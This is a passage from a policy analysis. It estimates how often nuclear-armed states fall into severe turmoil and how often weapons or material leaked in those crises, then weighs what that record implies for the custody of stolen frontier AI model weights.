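Each episode counts once, in the year it began. China's Cultural Revolution counts as one onset in 1966, although the violence and purges went on for years. The Soviet onset is January 1990, when the army fought in Baku. The same episode includes the August 1991 coup and the breakup of the Soviet Union.

Pakistan's bloodless coup of 1999 is the mildest of the six cases, but it qualifies because an armed force removed the government. China in 1966 is unusual because the head of the ruling party started the turmoil himself. It qualifies because of the factional violence that followed.

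### From six episodes to a yearly rate

Six episodes in 496 state-years is a raw rate of 1.2 per cent a year. With so few events, luck could have made that figure much too high or too low.

The usual way to deal with this is to assume that every state-year carries the same small chance of a new crisis and that one crisis does not change the chance of another. The number of crises then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If λ is the true yearly rate and T is the number of state-years, the probability of exactly n crises is e^(−λT) × (λT)^n ÷ n!. Over 496 state-years, the probability of exactly six crises is about one in seven if the true rate is 1 per cent and about one in fifteen if it is 2 per cent. Six crises are therefore compatible with either rate, though they fit the lower one better.

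That formula gives the likely count for a known rate, but a forecaster has to estimate the rate from the count. This requires a prior, which is an assumption about which rates were plausible before counting the events. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice when there is little other information, weights each possible rate λ in proportion to 1/√λ. This adds half an event to the count, so the estimate becomes 6.5 ÷ 496, or 1.3 per cent a year. It also gives a group of countries with no crises a small positive rate instead of an implausible zero.

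Combining the prior with the count gives a gamma distribution for the rate of turmoil, with shape 6.5 and rate parameter 496. The middle 95 per cent of that distribution runs from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent. Readers can check these limits by dividing the corresponding chi-squared cut-offs for 13 degrees of freedom, 5.01 and 24.74, by twice 496.

A yearly rate differs slightly from a probability, as Baum, de Neufville and Barrett explain in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018). If the yearly rate is λ, the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). At a rate of 1.3 per cent, a single state has about a 12 per cent chance of at least one event over ten years (range 5 to 22 per cent) and about a 48 per cent chance over 50 years.

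At the same rate, the nine current nuclear-armed states together would have a new episode every eight or nine years on average. The chance of at least one in the next decade would be about 69 per cent.

### Borderline cases

Five well-known crises fall outside the strict count but could qualify as broad turmoil:

- France, 1968: Millions of workers went on strike, and de Gaulle briefly left the country to see the commander of French forces in Germany. Nobody organised an armed challenge.
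- United States, 1974: Richard Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal. His defence secretary had reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. This is a weak case even for broad turmoil, because the handover followed the constitution.
- China, 1976: After Mao's death the Gang of Four, a radical group that included his widow, competed for the army's support for about a month before their rivals arrested them. Farley writes that access to nuclear weapons was apparently never in question.
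- Pakistan, 2007–09: The Pakistani Taliban fought the army in the north-west and attacked military sites elsewhere.
- United States, 2021: Supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the Capitol while Congress was certifying the election he had lost. Farley calls this an attempted self-coup, meaning that a sitting leader tries to keep power illegally. The armed forces took no part.

Adding all five to the original six gives 11 onsets and a rate of 2.3 per cent a year.

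Pakistan is the hardest of the five to leave out of the strict count, because the Taliban plainly organised an armed challenge to the state. The strict count excludes it because they never came close to replacing the government or splitting the army. Including Pakistan would mean also including Russia's war in Chechnya, which began in 1994, for a total of eight severe episodes. India's long insurgencies would arguably qualify too.

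Six more events qualify for the broad list: the arrest of the Soviet security chief Lavrenty Beria after Stalin's death in 1953, the removal of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Tiananmen protests of 1989, North Korea's execution of Jang Song Thaek in 2013, Pakistan's riots of May 2023 and the Chinese purge that began that year. They bring the list to 17, and a more thorough search would find more.

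Episodes can also be split or merged. The attack on Baku in January 1990 and the coup of August 1991 could count as two episodes because they had different causes and participants. The Moscow fighting of 1993 could count as part of the same crisis as the Soviet breakup because it grew out of disputes the breakup had left unresolved.

The table compares the results of these choices. All rates use the Jeffreys prior, and the last column gives the chance that a single state has at least one episode in ten years.

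| Choice | Onsets | State-years | Yearly rate | 95% interval | Ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 6 | 496 | 1.3% | 0.5–2.5% | 12% |
| India from 1974, Pakistan from 1988 | 6 | 530 | 1.2% | 0.5–2.3% | 12% |
| Soviet collapse and 1993 merged | 5 | 496 | 1.1% | 0.4–2.2% | 10% |
| Baku and August 1991 split | 7 | 496 | 1.5% | 0.6–2.8% | 14% |
| Chechnya and Pakistani Taliban added | 8 | 496 | 1.7% | 0.8–3.0% | 16% |
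| Broad turmoil, five cases added | 11 | 496 | 2.3% | 1.2–3.8% | 21% |
| Broad turmoil, longer list | 17 | 496 | 3.5% | 2.1–5.4% | 30% |

The choice of starting dates hardly changes the rate. Splitting or merging episodes changes it a little more, but every version of the strict count stays between 1.1 and 1.7 per cent. The definition of turmoil has the largest effect, since using the broad list nearly triples the rate. A forecaster who uses the broad rate should also assume a lower chance that any one episode leads to a leak.

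### Onsets and time spent in turmoil

The coup in Pakistan and the Wagner mutiny each lasted a day. The French generals held out for about four days, and the Moscow crisis of 1993 lasted two weeks. China's turmoil lasted about three years if it ended when the formal campaign did, in 1969, or more than five if it ended with Lin Biao's death in 1971. The Soviet episode lasted nearly two and a half years, up to the agreements of May 1992.

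Nuclear-armed states have spent a total of between five and eight years in severe turmoil, or 1.1 to 1.6 per cent of their state-years. This share is close to the onset rate because the average episode lasted about a year. But the average is misleading, because four of the episodes ended within two weeks and the other two lasted for years.

The onset rate is the right figure for estimating whether a crisis will begin, but it's a poor guide to how long guards will go unpaid or officers will be unsure whom to obey. China and the Soviet Union account for almost all the time in turmoil, so a forecaster worried about slow theft is in effect relying on two cases.

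### Three episodes in one country

Russia looks like a special case. Three of the six onsets happened in the Soviet Union or Russia, which has only 15 per cent of the state-years. If every state had the same rate of onsets, the chance of at least three of the six happening there would be about 5 per cent.

However, nobody singled out Russia before the crises happened. The chance that at least one country would have at least three of the six crises is about one in four. The clustering is therefore weak evidence that Russia is less stable than the others, though its politics may provide better evidence.

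Readers interested in stolen AI weights might want a rate for Russia, China and North Korea alone. These three states had four onsets in 156 state-years, which gives a rate of 2.9 per cent a year (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 6.1 per cent) and a 25 per cent chance over ten years.

Even that interval is too narrow. It allows for chance within a fixed group of countries, but the forecaster chose the group already knowing where the crises had been. Choosing another group can easily give a very different answer. The United States, Britain, Israel, India, North Korea and South Africa have had no severe episodes in 267 state-years, which gives an estimated rate of 0.2 per cent. North Korea could plausibly go in either group, since it is a dictatorship but has been stable.

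A better argument for treating Russia, China and North Korea separately is that they have no reliable way to replace a leader peacefully. The six episodes give this only limited support, because de Gaulle in 1961, Yeltsin in 1993 and Nawaz Sharif in 1999 had all won elections. A rate somewhat above 1.3 per cent seems reasonable for Russia, given its three episodes. China has had only one episode, which began in 1966, and North Korea has had none, so the case for a higher rate in those two countries rests on theories about dictatorships.

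### Iran and Turkey

Iran holds enriched uranium but has no known nuclear weapon. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, judged from the scale and nature of its enrichment programme that Iran seemed to want either a bomb or the ability to build one. Severe turmoil there could put uranium and enrichment technology at risk. But as far as outsiders know, Iran has no warheads to guard or launch codes to fight over, so a crisis there would reveal little about how a government keeps control of an arsenal.

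Including Iran would also mean including every other country that has had bomb-grade material without a bomb, along with all its years without turmoil. Adding only Iran because it is worrying would repeat the mistake of choosing cases after seeing the results.

Turkey raises a different difficulty. During the failed coup there in July 2016, rebel aircraft took off from Incirlik Air Base, where the United States stored dozens of nuclear weapons, according to The Jordan Times' *Nuclear weapons in civil war zones*. The turmoil was severe, but the weapons belonged to the United States, whose government was not under attack. Countries that host other states' weapons would be worth counting, but that count would need a separate total of state-years.

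### How this compares with coups everywhere

Political scientists have recorded many more coups than nuclear crises. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents the standard dataset and defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the country's leader. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets into a list of 2,141 possible events and excluded plots, rumours, rebellions and self-coups. This left 457 attempts in 94 states, almost exactly half of which succeeded.

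*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, an online analysis that uses a later version of their data, counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, or about 4 per cent a year.

Three of the six nuclear episodes clearly meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt: France in 1961, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Pakistan in 1999. Mao's campaign does not, because he was already in charge. The Wagner mutiny does not either, because Yevgeny Prigozhin demanded the removal of two officials, not the president. Moscow in 1993 is a debatable case. Three clear attempts in 496 state-years is a rate of 0.6 per cent a year, or 0.7 per cent with the Jeffreys prior, so nuclear-armed states have had coup attempts at roughly a sixth of the worldwide rate.

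The weapons probably do not explain much of this difference. A state has to be fairly rich and well organised to build a bomb, and such states have fewer coups anyway. Africa and the Americas account for more than two-thirds of the coup attempts that Powell and Thyne count, and Europe for only 2.6 per cent. A forecaster who applied the worldwide figure of 4 per cent to a nuclear-armed state would be relying mostly on data from very different countries.

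The worldwide figure of 491 is also less certain than it looks. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026. Excluding the 281 that never got beyond conspiracy leaves 880, about 80 per cent more than 491. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne warned users of their website to expect substantial revisions within weeks.

Large datasets also cover nuclear-armed states poorly. Powell and Thyne had to add the 1991 coup in Moscow from press reports, because none of the 14 earlier datasets included it, although several covered that year. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) uses a stricter definition, which requires at least one plotter to be serving in the military or security forces. It lists two successful coups in Pakistan, in 1971 and 1977, both before the country had nuclear weapons. It omits the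 1999 coup, which took place after Pakistan had acquired them, because it covers only coups against autocratic governments.

Adding a list of civil wars to a list of coups would not solve the problem, since the two overlap. Powell and Thyne judged that 38 events in one widely used dataset of armed conflicts were really coups.

### Episodes nobody knows about

Some incidents involving nuclear weapons stayed secret for decades. Scouras gives the example of a Soviet submarine captain who reportedly prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, an incident that became public only in 2002. He assumes that other close calls remain secret. Pauly and Sagan, in *The Conundrum of Close Calls*, were still presenting new evidence in the 2010s about test sites and weapons threatened during political crises.

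Secrecy is a bigger problem for counting leaks than for counting onsets of turmoil. A government can hide a near miss at a weapons depot more easily than tanks in the capital, so the list of severe episodes is probably nearly complete for most of the ten states.

North Korea is the obvious exception, as was China in the 1960s and 1970s. A mutiny that loyal troops put down inside a barracks there might never have become known abroad. Powell and Thyne looked for this kind of bias in their own data. They had found no evidence for 171 of the coup attempts alleged in earlier datasets, and they checked whether these came mainly from particular regions or decades. The differences were not statistically significant. That is somewhat reassuring about the world in general, but it is little help in judging a country that keeps out almost all foreign reporters.

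One hidden episode would raise the main estimate from 1.3 to 1.5 per cent, and two would raise it to 1.7 per cent. It would take many hidden crises to change the estimate as much as the choice between the severe and broad definitions of turmoil does.

### Does a rate from 1961 still apply?

According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, coup attempts fell from around a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year after 2010. If turmoil in nuclear-armed states has declined in the same way, a rate that includes the French and Chinese crises of the 1960s is too high for the present.

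The six episodes do not show a clear decline in the rate of turmoil. Three began before the end of 1991, a rate of 1.4 per cent per state-year, and three began after it, a rate of 1.1 per cent. Only one has begun since the end of 2000, compared with about three expected at the average rate over those 219 state-years. A shortfall that large would happen by chance about one time in five, so the risk may have been lower in the last 25 years, or the low count may be due to luck.

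More history will not settle this question soon. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist who contributed to Scouras's volume, points out that rare disasters are hard to study partly because they can arise from many combinations of causes, some with unknown base rates. The six episodes all began differently, with a colonial war, a leader's attack on his own party, a collapsing union, a fight between a president and a parliament, the dismissal of an army chief and a quarrel over a private army.

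The risk in a given year can also differ greatly from the average. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Indians, a baseball team that had won the World Series twice in 114 years, or 1.8 per cent a year. Bookmakers gave the strong 2018 team a 17 per cent chance. The same seems to be true of coups. The London School of Economics' *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project covering 150 countries over four decades, found that rapid political and economic changes predict coups more reliably than long-run conditions alone. A nuclear-armed state whose economy is collapsing should therefore get a rate well above 1.3 per cent, even if it has been stable for decades.

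## What leaked in these crises and what held

As far as outsiders know, no complete nuclear weapon reached an unauthorised group in any of these crises. Thieves took bomb material after the Soviet breakup. A. Q. Khan's network sold designs from Pakistan, which had not collapsed. In August 1991, coup leaders took control of the Soviet arsenal from the president for about three days.

| Case | Complete weapons | Bomb material | Designs and know-how | Use control |
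|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1961 | Test team kept the device | No known loss | No known loss | Rebels never gained it |
| China, 1966–71 | No known loss | No known loss | No known loss | Lin Biao raised the alert, apparently without asking Mao |
| Soviet Union, 1990–92 | None known missing; guards of some warheads in Ukraine had changed sides by 1993 | Thefts from 1992 | Unconfirmed transfer of manuals to Ukraine | Plotters cut off the president |
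| Russia, 1993 | No known loss | Thefts from naval sites that year, with no known link to the fighting | No known loss | Generals hesitated for hours over whom to obey |
| Russia, 2023 | No known loss | No known loss | No known loss | No known change |
| Pakistan since 1988 | No known loss | No known loss | Centrifuge and warhead designs sold abroad | Army kept it through the 1999 coup |
| North Korea, 1994 and 2011 successions | No known loss | No known loss | Government sold technology to Syria | Stayed with the Kims |

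"No known loss" is stronger evidence in some columns than in others. Giles, in Sokolski and Tertrais, expects governments to overstate their control during a crisis. He says Russia did so in 1992 to keep the United States out of its talks with the other republics. Even an honest government may not know what it has lost. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that it could not account for 2.8 tons of plutonium, and a later report said the same of 3.2 tons of highly enriched uranium. Bunn thinks it very likely that nobody stole any of it, but the records were too poor to prove that. Warheads are easier to count because each has a serial number. Designs are the hardest to check because the original stays in place when someone copies it.

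Nuclear secrets and material have also leaked from calm countries. American bomb designs reached the Soviet Union early in the nuclear age. In the 1960s, hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium apparently went missing from a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, and Bunn thinks senior managers probably stole it for Israel. Counting Khan's sales, at least three serious leaks have happened without a collapse. Bunn concludes that complacency causes more nuclear security problems than turmoil does.

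But calm countries have had far more time to leak. Nuclear-armed states have spent only five to eight of their nearly 500 state-years in severe turmoil. Three leaks in about 490 calm years is a rate of 0.6 per cent a year. If the Soviet breakup counts as one leak, the rate in turmoil is 12 to 20 per cent a year. Adding all of Bunn's 20 or so documented thefts to the calm years would still leave their rate lower. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, and Leonid Smirnov began taking uranium from the Luch plant only as the Soviet episode was ending. Even so, Bunn could be right that most leaks happen in calm years, and a year of turmoil could still be much more dangerous than a calm one.

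### How little zero leaks in six episodes proves

Suppose every severe episode carries the same chance, p, that an unauthorised group gets a complete weapon, and the episodes do not affect one another. The chance of getting through all six without a loss is then (1 − p)^6. That is 53 per cent if p is 10 per cent, and still 12 per cent if p is 30 per cent, so the clean record does not rule out a high risk.

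The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which six clean episodes would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^6 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6), which is 39 per cent. The record is strong evidence against any chance higher than that, but weak evidence about lower ones.

The Jeffreys prior for a proportion gives a single best estimate by adding half a leak and half a clean episode to the count. The estimate is (0 + 0.5) ÷ (6 + 1), or about 7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from almost zero to 33 per cent. Another common prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, gives 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5 per cent. The two estimates differ this much because there is so little data.

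The estimate depends even more on how Ukraine is coded. By 1993 the guards of some warheads there had sworn allegiance to the new state, so those weapons had left Moscow's custody. If that counts as a leak, the estimate rises from 7 per cent to (1 + 0.5) ÷ 7, or about 21 per cent, with an interval from 2 to 56 per cent. Whether it counts is debatable, because the new holder was a recognised government. The 7 per cent estimate covers only the narrower danger of weapons reaching rebels, criminals or terrorists.

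| What counts | Leaks and episodes | Jeffreys estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete weapon reaches an unauthorised group | 0 of 6 | 7% | 39% |
| Ukraine's custody or the uranium thefts added | 1 of 6 | 21% | 58% |
| Khan's sales added as well | 2 of 6 | 36% | 73% |
| Complete weapons, China and the Soviet Union only | 0 of 2 | 17% | 78% |
| Complete weapons, longer list of broad turmoil | 0 of 17 | 3% | 16% |

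Ukraine's custody of Soviet weapons and the uranium thefts both grew out of the Soviet breakup, so counting both still gives one episode out of six with a leak. Khan's sales do not really belong in the table, since the 1999 coup did not cause them. The row for China and the Soviet Union shows how much the main estimate depends on four crises that ended within two weeks. Pakistan's coup in particular was an easy test of custody, because the army that seized power already had the weapons.

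The crisis is a better unit to count than the warhead. Warheads in a depot share the same guards and commander, so one disloyal unit could put all of them at risk. Counting warheads would also make the record look much better. At its peak the Soviet arsenal had tens of thousands of warheads, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, and none is known to have gone missing.

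### What kept the weapons in place

**Officers who refused or waited.** General Thiry stalled the rebels at Reggan, and in August 1991 the heads of three Soviet services reportedly agreed to block the plotters' orders. Yuri Maksimov, who commanded the strategic missile forces, also visibly lowered the alert level of his mobile missiles. Tertrais writes in the introduction to his book with Sokolski that Maksimov allegedly did this to reassure Washington. Peter Pry suggests in *War Scare* that Maksimov recalled the missiles to their bases to allow direct supervision of the crews.

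In Ukraine many officers changed sides, and custody of the warheads moved when the storage staff also took the oath. Feaver points out that military professionalism depends on having a state to be loyal to, and that it weakens when the state stops paying. Officers' restraint explains much of what happened in 1961 and 1991, but it was least dependable after the Soviet Union collapsed. Giles notes that Paris seems to have given the team at Reggan no instructions in case rebels came for the device. He recommends that leaders send nuclear staff explicit orders at the start of a crisis.

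China's 22 Base and the 12th Main Directorate in Moscow both stored warheads apart from launch units, which kept them out of reach of a mutinous unit. Soviet strategic submarines, however, carried their warheads on board. During the August 1991 coup, the Northern Fleet's submarines were reportedly ready to fire from port, with only the codes and the crews to prevent a launch.

Storing bombs apart from aircraft did not help much against an order from the top. When the alert order came at the air base near Khabarovsk, the storage crews brought out the bombs and loaded them onto aircraft.

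**Early removal from unstable regions.** By the time the Soviet Union broke up, the army had taken tactical weapons out of most of the republics. Those still in Ukraine became a subject of bargaining. Feaver traces part of that dispute to a small mistake, in which Ukrainian officers received an order to swear loyalty to Russia that was meant only for Russians. Ukraine's leaders responded by stopping the withdrawal of tactical weapons and trying to gain access to the launch controls of the strategic ones.

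Moving weapons is itself risky. Pauly and Sagan point out that the flight from Baku, which was meant to protect the weapons, exposed them to the crowd on the runway. Removal works best before such a crowd gathers. Early removal probably prevented more trouble than it caused, because without it up to ten more new states could have inherited nuclear weapons.

**Locks and specialist assembly.** The French device needed the mechanism in its test tower, and Ukraine's warheads needed codes held in Moscow. Some weapons also need parts replaced regularly. Giles notes that the polonium-210 used to start the chain reaction in some designs has a half-life of 138 days. A thief without specialists to replace it would eventually have an unreliable bomb.

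Pakistan's weapons reportedly had no coded locks in 1999, and the army still kept them safe. Locks were evidently unnecessary while the army was united, but we can infer little from this about how safe the weapons would be if it split. The uranium that Smirnov carried home also had no lock protecting it.

Giles argues that the longer political uncertainty lasts, the more likely a government is to lose control of its weapons. The record fits his argument reasonably well. None of the four short crises is known to have caused a leak. Of the two long ones, the Soviet breakup did cause a leak, but China's turmoil, which lasted longer, apparently did not. China had closed borders, no obvious buyers and, from 1967, an army garrison in charge of the weapons plant. In Russia the borders had opened, thieves thought they could find buyers and wages had lost most of their value. Time matters mainly because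 it gives insiders the chance to find a way out and a buyer.

American aid and diplomacy helped persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up their weapons. China kept control of its weapons in the 1960s without such help, so outside help is not always necessary. Bomb material in Russia is a better test of what happens without help, because Western aid improved security there only slowly and thieves were still stealing uranium in the meantime.

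Feaver warns that a less skilful outside power could have made things worse. He also suggests announcing in advance that other governments will judge any claimant to power by how safely it looks after nuclear weapons. He acknowledges that in August 1991 this would have favoured the plotters, who briefly controlled the arsenal.

Giles thinks the French generals' low opinion of nuclear weapons was probably pivotal in 1961. Challe asked Thiry to keep the device, but he sent nobody to fetch it and did not cut the base's link to Paris. Other groups have shown more interest in nuclear weapons. Italy's Red Brigades kidnapped the American general James Dozier in 1981 and questioned him about where NATO kept its nuclear weapons and how it guarded them. In 2001 terrorist teams scouted Russian weapons stores. A government cannot assume that rebels in a future crisis will want the weapons as little as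 the French generals did.

The custodians' loyalty and the length of the crisis mattered most in these comparisons. Separate storage and locks gave the guards time and made theft less useful, but the guards still had to decide which government to serve.

### Were the near misses really near?

A pilot who avoids a collision has shown that collisions are a danger and also that pilots can avoid them. Pauly and Sagan take this puzzle from research on organisations and propose three questions for settling it:

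- How close was the disaster? If a power station has five safety devices and four fail, that is closer than if two fail.
- What prevented it? A safeguard designed for the purpose is evidence of safety, while good fortune is not.
- What did the organisation learn? If it changed nothing, the same thing could happen again.

The rebels would have needed to fly a regiment in to Reggan, so the episode was less of a close call than the legend suggests. Thiry's separate link to Paris helped, but much still depended on which side he chose. Giles concludes that French control held by "good fortune, not design". De Gaulle seems to have learned from the episode, since the following year he made sure that only the president could order a nuclear strike.

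Security in Baku looks worse. The army had apparently not planned for a large uprising there, so it improvised, and Pauly and Sagan cannot tell whether the weapons on the bombers had locks. But the army responded by emptying depots in other republics.

In August 1991 the coup plotters took away President Gorbachev's means of controlling nuclear weapons and raised the alert level. Pauly and Sagan, drawing on the journalist David Hoffman's account of the command system, find it plausible that the plotters could also have launched weapons. Gorbachev and Yeltsin apparently left the command system itself unchanged afterwards.

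Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, is much calmer about the nuclear age as a whole. He rejects the claim that luck prevented catastrophe, and finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been prudent and careful. The incidents he examines range from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He was more guarded in 2013, when he warned against optimistic conclusions and asked whether anyone would bet on another 60 years of the same care. The two positions are compatible, because past leaders' care doesn't guarantee that their successors will be careful.

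Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes that the world has been lucky, and finds that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais could cite the same officer as a responsible professional whom Chatham House would cite as a lucky exception. They disagree about what most other officers would have done in his place, which one incident can't show.

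Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, finds much of the alarm about nuclear weapons excessive and notes that the Soviet collapse did not lead to a nuclear detonation. But he doubts that anyone can explain why a thermonuclear war has never happened, given that historians still disagree about what caused the First World War. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, a review of research on nuclear crises, warns that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous. Andrew Bennett adds that public lists of close calls are biased and incomplete because governments keep some close calls secret, so the lists can set only a lower limit on the risk.

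Most of this wider argument is about weapons being fired, by mistake or in a war. False alarms are weak evidence about whether a depot's guards would stay loyal in a civil war, so Tertrais could be right about nearly all of them and still be too optimistic about custody of the weapons.

New evidence could count against each of these writers:

- Tertrais's view would suffer if archives showed that armed men came to the airfield near Baku for the bombs and that only chance kept them away.
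- Pauly and Sagan would have to move Baku towards the safe side if records showed that the army had planned the evacuation and locked the weapons, because their second question gives credit for preparation.
- Feaver finds that the Soviet case mostly supports the pessimists. That reading would weaken if closer research kept making the near misses look less serious, as Tertrais's work on Reggan partly did.
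- Giles would have to revise his verdict on France if a contingency order from Paris to defend or disable the device came to light.
- Bunn's claim that thefts have not happened amid turmoil would fail if investigators tied one to a coup or a breakup. Smirnov's case already comes close.

On the present evidence, Tertrais is persuasive about Reggan, but nobody knows enough about Baku to be sure. August 1991 fits his view least well, because Gorbachev lost control of the Soviet nuclear forces and did not regain it until the coup had failed.

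## What the record implies for states holding stolen AI models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No company or government appears to have announced one since, though if a state stole a frontier model's weights, the public might not hear about it for years. The estimates below therefore concern hypothetical states, although several governments could probably come to hold stolen models.

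### Who could steal a frontier model

The usual starting point is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which grades a company's defences on five levels. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) restates the levels. A company at level 3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders. At level 4 it can probably stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, and at level 5 it could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations.

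According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminals and insiders (level 3). Others have made no public commitment. The report cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and it predicts that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years.

Work on the highest security level has continued since RAND's study. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets and for equipment whose stray emissions could reveal data. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. A state with a first-rate intelligence service could probably steal a frontier model today if it made that a priority.

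RAND grades attackers by skill, not by country. Among America's rivals, China and Russia are the obvious candidates. North Korea is plausible too, since the FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

Recent intrusions have come fairly close to the weights. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, describes several. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. In July, three researchers at a security firm used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the repository that holds most of the company's code. OpenAI says the repository does not contain model weights.

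In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia. The US Department of Justice charged him with intercepting conversations (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Reuters reported that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture, but this does not show that the Saudi government directed him. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had taken model weights (The Western Journal, *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*).

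If a country like Saudi Arabia obtained a frontier model, the nuclear record would be a poor guide to what happened next, because it covers only states that managed to build a bomb. For Russia, China and North Korea, the record at least includes their own history.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A company may not notice that its model has been copied, because it still has the original, and a state that stole a copy undetected would have good reason to keep quiet.

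### Theft and distillation

American officials often use "theft" to mean distillation, in which a company sends a very large number of questions to a rival's model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at six and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

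The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes an April White House memorandum describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation by entities based mainly in China. The day before the memorandum, a House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The passage CNAS quotes from the bill concerns "model extraction attacks", but someone who read only the bill's title could easily think that model weights had been stolen.

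Distillation trains a different model to learn some of the original's abilities, without taking the original's weights. Someone who steals the weights gets an exact copy and can remove the safeguards, because many of them are in the weights. A distilled model is therefore not evidence that a state holds stolen weights. Many Chinese companies also publish their best models for anyone to download, so there would be nothing left to leak in a later crisis.

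### Copies, storage and deletion

Weights are much easier to steal than nuclear material. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Frontier companies rarely disclose the size of their models, but one ten times larger would still fit on a few drives. An employee with access to a model could take all of it in a single copy, whereas Leonid Smirnov needed at least 20 thefts to collect his uranium.

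Smirnov also needed a buyer, but someone who takes a model can just post it online. By March 2023, a copy of Meta's LLaMA model was on public file-sharing networks, about a week after Meta gave approved researchers access. LLaMA was not a frontier model, and it was leaked by someone with permission to hold it rather than stolen from Meta, but the case shows how quickly a copy can become public.

Copying also defeats two of the methods that protected nuclear weapons. Russian and Ukrainian officials could check the serial number of every warhead that left Ukraine, but a government can never prove that nobody has made another copy of a file. The Soviet army made its weapons safer in 1990 by flying them out of the restive republics, but moving a model to another data centre doesn't secure it if somebody has already copied it.

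Separate storage is also much harder for a model than for a bomb. China's 22 Base could keep warheads in a mountain because a warhead deters an enemy even in storage. A model is useful only while it is running, and to run it engineers have to load the weights onto working servers. A state could encrypt its stored copies and divide the keys among several people. *AI Security Priorities* discusses hardware that would protect weights more strongly, the nearest equivalent to the coded lock on a warhead. In a crisis, a government would still have to trust the engineers who set up those protections.

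These differences all raise the chance of a leak, but deletion could lower it. The French team at Reggan had to set off a nuclear explosion to keep its device from the rebels, whereas a loyal custodian can wipe a drive holding a model in minutes. However, he has to know where all the copies are and decide when to delete them, and a government that denies having the model may never have given him instructions for doing so.

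### Chips, staff and rules

As with a warhead, a group can have custody of a model without being able to use it. Rebels who seized a drive containing the model would still need a data centre, electricity and people who knew how to run it.

How much the need for hardware limits a thief depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. A server or two of high-end chips can run a single copy of an open model with about a trillion parameters, which a well-funded criminal group could manage. Running thousands of copies at once would be harder. Even China would be constrained, since the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. North Korea would be much more constrained. A shortage of chips reduces the harm a faction could do with a model, but it hardly reduces the chance that somebody copies one, and a faction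 without chips could still post the weights online for others to run.

The lack of established custody rules probably raises the risk. By 1991 the Soviet Union had decades of practice in guarding warheads and an organisation that did nothing else. A state that had just stolen a model would have neither. But inexperience may matter less than this comparison suggests, because China's separate storage system was only about two years old when the Cultural Revolution began, and no faction is known to have got a warhead. An intelligence service would also treat a stolen model as a state secret from the first day. The model would be most exposed later, when the service needed engineers from companies or universities to make it work.

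In an informal post, *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, Banerjee argues that attackers would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model. If he is right, a state would run its copy privately with a small staff, which would limit the number of people who could leak it. Secrecy would also prevent the sort of outside help that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan received after 1991, since no foreign government can offer to secure a model it doesn't know exists.

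### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Plutonium stolen in 1992 could still be used in a bomb today, but a stolen model loses much of its value as other developers catch up. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a leak adds little to the danger.

Edwards and Emberson measured how long this takes in a May 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day up to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. They compared the models using an index that combines many benchmarks.

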